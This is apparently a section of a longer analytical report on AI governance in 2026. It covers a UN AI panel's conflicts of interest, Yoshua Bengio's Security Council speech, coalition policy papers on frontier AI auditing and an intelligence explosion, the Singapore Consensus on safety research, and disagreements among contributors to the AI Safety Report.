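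The question of interests arose again the same week, when Ahmed (2026) reported on 25 September, in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties*, that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the UN had acknowledged "conflicts" of interest. The brief gives no sign that anyone bought leniency for OpenAI, since the panel concluded that basic cybersecurity practices had been overlooked. But interests can affect which subjects a panel chooses. Tucker and colleagues had asked in July for published declarations of interests, which would have let readers judge the allegation for themselves.

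### Bengio's other voice

Two days after the brief, Bengio addressed the UN Security Council. Bengio, in *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*, called the dangers "real and imminent" and told governments that "we must act now". He wanted them to:

- license the most advanced AI, as they do medicine, aviation and nuclear energy
- require liability insurance
- make developers show independent experts that a system is safe, both before training it and before deploying it
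- make developers monitor and report all security incidents
- back technical solutions with international agreements

Most of these proposals had appeared in the coalition papers Bengio signed in 2023 and 2024, although compulsory insurance went further than those papers had. Aviation and nuclear power, which had been presented on Monday as sources of options for decision-makers, became part of Bengio's argument for licensing on Wednesday.

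He has always been open about this side of his work, and said at the July launch that he and Ressa were both active in policy discussions outside the UN. Members serve in a personal capacity, the resolution doesn't require them to keep quiet, and the text of the speech doesn't mention the panel. He also has less formal power over the panel's work than over the AI Safety Report, because no rule gives a co-chair the final say over what the other 39 members write. The brief is more cautious than the speech, much as the interim report was more cautious than the *Science* paper in May 2024. This is some evidence that he can keep the two jobs separate.

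Listeners may find it harder to tell when Bengio is speaking for the panel. A diplomat who read the brief on Monday and heard its best-known author on Wednesday could easily take the speech for the panel's conclusion. The co-chairs sometimes change roles in mid-sentence. At the launch, Ressa interrupted her answer about governments that fail to act to say she was "speaking not as a panel chair". Bengio argues that recommendations from the panel would politicise its evidence. If so, recommendations from its co-chair on the same subject in the same week probably do some of the same damage. They also strengthen the American case that the panel is a step towards regulation.

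Bengio also has a professional interest in the subject as co-president of LawZero, a non-profit that works on safer AI. He told the Council that the world needs technical solutions "that make AI safe by design". He plainly believes this, and nothing suggests that he stands to make money from it, but the resolution requires members to disclose interests of this kind.

Barring everyone with strong opinions would leave the panel without many of the people who understand the subject best. A narrower rule would be enough, such as asking co-chairs not to campaign on a topic in the weeks before and after a brief on it. The members could adopt such a rule themselves in the written procedures that the British representative asked them to publish.

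## Self-organised papers after the first commissioned report

Bengio was not the only contributor to the commissioned reports who made policy recommendations elsewhere. Researchers clearly kept writing coalition papers after May 2024. The nearest thing to a count is in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (Bommasani, 2025), which lists nine examples of policy papers by large groups from different institutions. One dates from 2018, three from 2023 and five from 2024 or 2025. These are only examples, so they can't show whether researchers wrote fewer coalition papers once the commissioned reports began.

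Self-organised papers continued to appear in 2026. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) proposed that outsiders inspect AI developers much as accountants inspect a company's books. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) asked what governments should do if AI systems take over AI research.

| | Brundage and colleagues | Chan and colleagues |
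|---|---|---|
| Published | January 2026 | September 2026 |
| Authors | 48 | 22 |
| Authors at a leading AI developer | 0 | 4 |
| Authors with a role in the 2026 AI Safety Report | 10 | 6 |
| Outside readers thanked by name | 13 | 4 |

The row on the AI Safety Report leaves out people who only read early drafts. Including them would add four authors to the January paper and two to the September one.

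### Audits and the meaning of 48 names

Brundage and colleagues want independent experts to see confidential company information and check whether developers' claims about safety and security are true. They define four levels of assurance. At the lowest, which matches the best current practice, auditors still take much of what the company tells them on trust. At the highest, they could rule out any serious deception by the company. The authors recommend the lowest level for all frontier AI and the second for the leading companies, and concede that the top two are not yet feasible.

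The auditing paper makes eight recommendations, several of them for governments. For example, it recommends that policymakers set up a non-profit "auditor of auditors" and require audits when public bodies buy AI for uses such as health and defence. The neutrality rule would have kept these recommendations out of the AI Safety Report. Yet Bengio, his scientific adviser Sören Mindermann and eight of the 33 writers of the report's 2026 edition signed the paper, which came out a month before that edition.

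According to a note on the new paper's first page, being an author "does not entail endorsement of all claims in the paper", except for Miles Brundage. Readers therefore can't tell from the author list whether Bengio, for example, wants an auditor of auditors. A similar note on the 2020 coalition paper made the same exception for five people.

Other groups credit people more informatively. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco and Trager, 2025), a memo with authors from 18 institutions, marks the "primary authors" who contributed most to its direction and content, so readers can at least tell whose argument it mainly is. Lucia Velasco also wrote for the 2026 AI Safety Report.

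None of the auditing paper's 48 authors listed a leading AI developer as an employer, but six worked at METR, Apollo Research or Transluce, which evaluate AI models and could expect more work if governments required audits. Brundage and colleagues discuss the danger that auditors go easy on the companies that pay them. They suggest insurers or regulators could pay instead, but recommend only more research on the question.

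The paper's first reference is the 2025 edition of the AI Safety Report, to which 96 experts contributed. The paper cites it for a general opening statement that frontier AI is rapidly transforming society.

### A paper on the intelligence explosion

Chan and colleagues use the AI Safety Report for more than background in their paper on an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems improve AI so quickly that years of progress take months or less. Better systems would do more of the research, which would produce still better systems. But each improvement tends to be harder to find than the last, so the outcome depends on which effect is stronger.

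The authors express this balance as a number, *r*, the returns to research effort. Once AI does all the research, progress slows if *r* is below 1, continues at a constant pace if it is 1, and accelerates if it is above 1. Estimates from three fields of AI research range from 1.2 to 1.9. If *r* stayed in that range and nothing else slowed progress, it would be ten times faster than today within about a year and a half.

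Chan and colleagues stress that the data are limited and that something else, such as a lack of computing power, might well hinder an intelligence explosion. Nobody yet knows whether experiments need more computing power as models grow. If they do, the limited evidence suggests that better software alone could not cause such an explosion.

This is a fairly careful evidence synthesis. In the executive summary of the 2026 AI Safety Report, Bengio and colleagues had given the subject half a sentence, writing that progress up to 2030 could slow down, continue at its current rate or speed up dramatically, for example "if AI systems begin to speed up AI research itself". The volunteers also had newer evidence from Anthropic, which reported that AI completed 26% of its research and development work with only high-level human supervision in August 2026, up from 1% in March. The 2026 report came out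 in February, too early to include these figures, but the 22 volunteers answered to nobody and could publish them in September.

They go well beyond a synthesis and recommend that policymakers urgently find out how far companies have automated their research, develop ways to steer and constrain an intelligence explosion, and prepare society for its effects. The measures they propose include compulsory reporting, outside evaluation of new systems before companies use them internally, limits on how much capabilities may grow in a given period, and ways to pause particular work at data centres.

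Most of these measures are listed as things policymakers "should consider", which is milder than the "must be prepared" of the October 2023 coalition paper. Four of the 22 authors worked at OpenAI, Anthropic or Microsoft, so company authors may again have softened the wording. But seven had also signed the *Science* version of the October paper, and they may have preferred gentler wording because an intelligence explosion is more speculative. The authors also warn that a badly designed rule could let a government hold back every company except its favourite.

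Chan and colleagues cite the 2026 AI Safety Report three times. In two of those places, they also cite the *Science* paper *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* for the same claim. One of the two claims is that losing control of AI could, at the extreme, lead to human extinction. Readers can't tell from the paired reference numbers which source is the synthesis and which is the policy paper, or that Bengio led both.

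The volunteers wrote for the same readers as the commissioned reports. *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, the think tank GovAI's summary of the paper, says that policymakers, "including heads of government", urgently need to prepare. The famous names still helped to get attention. Olson (2026) covered the paper for the news site Axios on 28 September in *"Window for action may close" if AI begins improving itself*, under a headline about a warning from "AI pioneers".

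Both 2026 papers are on arXiv despite its new rule on position papers, and their acknowledgements describe only informal feedback. Moderators may have classed the papers as research. Whatever the reason, the rule has not kept every self-organised paper off arXiv.

### The Singapore Consensus

One series of documents fits neither category well. In April 2025 Singapore hosted a conference of more than 100 people from 11 countries, which produced *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025). An eight-member committee that included Bengio, Stuart Russell and Max Tegmark prepared a draft. Two of the five people who coordinated the writing worked for the Infocomm Media Development Authority, a Singapore government agency.

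Singapore's government was thus closer to the text than governments had been to the coalition papers, although no group of states had asked for the document or nominated anyone to work on it. Song and colleagues list the participants but do not explain who invited them or how they were chosen. The list is broad and includes people from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, from the British, Japanese and Korean AI safety institutes, and from the campaign group ControlAI. All of them took part as individuals.

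The committee sent its draft to every participant, and several rounds of revision followed, in writing and in person. The reviewers were also the contributors, as in some of the coalition papers. The published account mentions no vote and no way to record dissent, so "consensus" rests on the writers' judgement of what participants broadly accepted. That broad acceptance still has some value because the participants included employees of competing companies.

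It probably helped that Song and colleagues recommend research rather than laws, and exclude research on AI policy. They want better ways to assess the risks of AI systems, to build systems that people can trust, and to monitor and control them after release. Their most useful idea is "areas of mutual interest", meaning safety work that competitors can share with little disadvantage to themselves. They point out that Boeing and Airbus collaborate on safety information although they are competitors. In AI, companies and governments could share the thresholds at which they consider a risk unacceptable.

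Song and colleagues rely heavily on the AI Safety Report. They take their definition of general-purpose AI from it, draw research proposals from it and from other agendas, and note which of its chapters corresponds to a section of their own. They also exaggerate its support, describing it as "backed by 33 governments", which seems to count the EU, the OECD and the UN as governments. Bommasani, who helped to write that edition, similarly credits it with "the endorsement of 30 nations", though the report disclaims any such endorsement.

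Singapore held a second meeting in May 2026, with participants from 13 countries. The resulting update, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), describes itself as an "agenda-focused complement" to the AI Safety Report. The government agency shared the secretariat with two non-profits, Concordia AI and the Future of Life Institute, the latter of which had campaigned in 2023 for a pause in training the most powerful models.

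The update says it is "not a policy document", but one section sorts research priorities by policy area, from cyberattacks to child safety, to guide funding, standards and international coordination. It also says that better methods are not enough "without stronger incentives and accountability mechanisms" to make developers use them. Most people would call that policy advice, though it names no law. A companion report sets out ten principles for managing the risks of AI agents. They are closer to instructions for companies than to research questions, and include giving an agent no more access than it needs and being able to interrupt it.

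The Singapore group's original limit to research priorities lasted about a year. The group had set this limit itself when it described its scope, whereas an outside rule restricted the commissioned reports.

### Public disagreement among contributors

Contributors to the AI Safety Report do not all want the same things. In November 2026, three of them published a programme quite different from the earlier examples. Sayash Kapoor and Rishi Bommasani had been in the 2026 writing group, and Arvind Narayanan was a senior adviser.

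In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announce a non-profit research organisation and set out its outlook. They think AI will transform society, but that how fast it does so depends more on people and organisations than on what the models can do. In their view, institutions are a source of stability but "need serious reforms". They call resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks and argue that it must become central.

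Kapoor and colleagues' main example is medicine. AI may find promising drugs much faster, but clinical trials will still take years. They ask whether regulators could speed up testing, whereas many people simply conclude that the benefits will come slowly. They therefore criticise people who treat slowing AI down as the main way to keep society safe, and those who defend existing institutions for their own sake.

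Kapoor and colleagues disagree most sharply with Chan and colleagues about whether AI can do AI research. Chan and colleagues cite a system that ran its own experiments and wrote a paper good enough to pass peer review at a workshop of a leading conference, as evidence of how far automation has come. Kapoor and colleagues report that when they tested AI agents on open-ended research, expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers outright. Both results can be true, since workshops usually have lower standards than a conference's main programme, and newer models may do better when Kapoor and colleagues repeat their tests. But Chan and colleagues want governments to prepare urgently for an explosion in AI capabilities, while Kapoor and colleagues want more evidence on whether one is coming.

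Three of the September paper's 22 authors, Tom Davidson, Sam Manning and Girish Sastry, had been in the same writing group as Kapoor and Bommasani. All five could accept that progress might slow, continue or accelerate. This counts in favour of the neutrality rule, which let people who favoured conflicting policies produce a common text.

Bommasani has worked on nearly every kind of document discussed here: two editions of the commissioned report, the auditing paper, the November essay and a report on state policy for California's governor. The last of these, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Chayes, Cuéllar and colleagues, 2025), lists Bommasani and Scott Singer, another writer of the 2026 AI Safety Report, as lead writers. A government can therefore get policy advice from these experts by asking for it.

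### Replacement or division of labour

The coalition papers of 2026 are strong evidence that such papers were more than a stopgap until governments commissioned something better. But they do seem to leave part of the work of surveying risks to the commissioned report. In October 2023, Bengio and his co-authors used much of a very short paper to argue that AI was dangerous. Chan and colleagues cover biological attacks, cyberattacks, job losses and loss of control in one sentence with two references, then move on to their own subject. One of those references is still a coalition paper, so the commissioned report has not taken over all of this work.

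The other reading is a division of labour, and Bommasani gives the clearest version. Bommasani argues that good policy needs people to generate evidence, people to synthesise it and a process for finding out what scientists agree on. In this view, the AI Safety Report is the best synthesis available and should stick to that job. Large-group policy papers make "inroads towards consensus" on particular topics but cannot replace a proper process. Bommasani therefore proposes that NeurIPS, the leading AI conference, develop one, drawing on lessons from the IPCC. Bommasani wrote this before the UN Panel existed.

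Most of the evidence fits this reading better. Because of the neutrality rule, contributors with recommendations needed another outlet. The commissioned report may even have led to more coalition papers, because it brought together dozens of experts who were not allowed to give advice in it.

But nobody formally divided the work between synthesising evidence and recommending policy, and the two jobs overlap. Chan and colleagues synthesise evidence as well as recommending policy, and the Singapore group drifted from research into advice. The same people also do both jobs, so they cite their own work. Experts in every field do this, and it doesn't make the evidence worse. An official who sees a proposal cite the AI Safety Report should still check how many names appear on both. The citation would be more impressive if opponents of the proposal relied on the same report.
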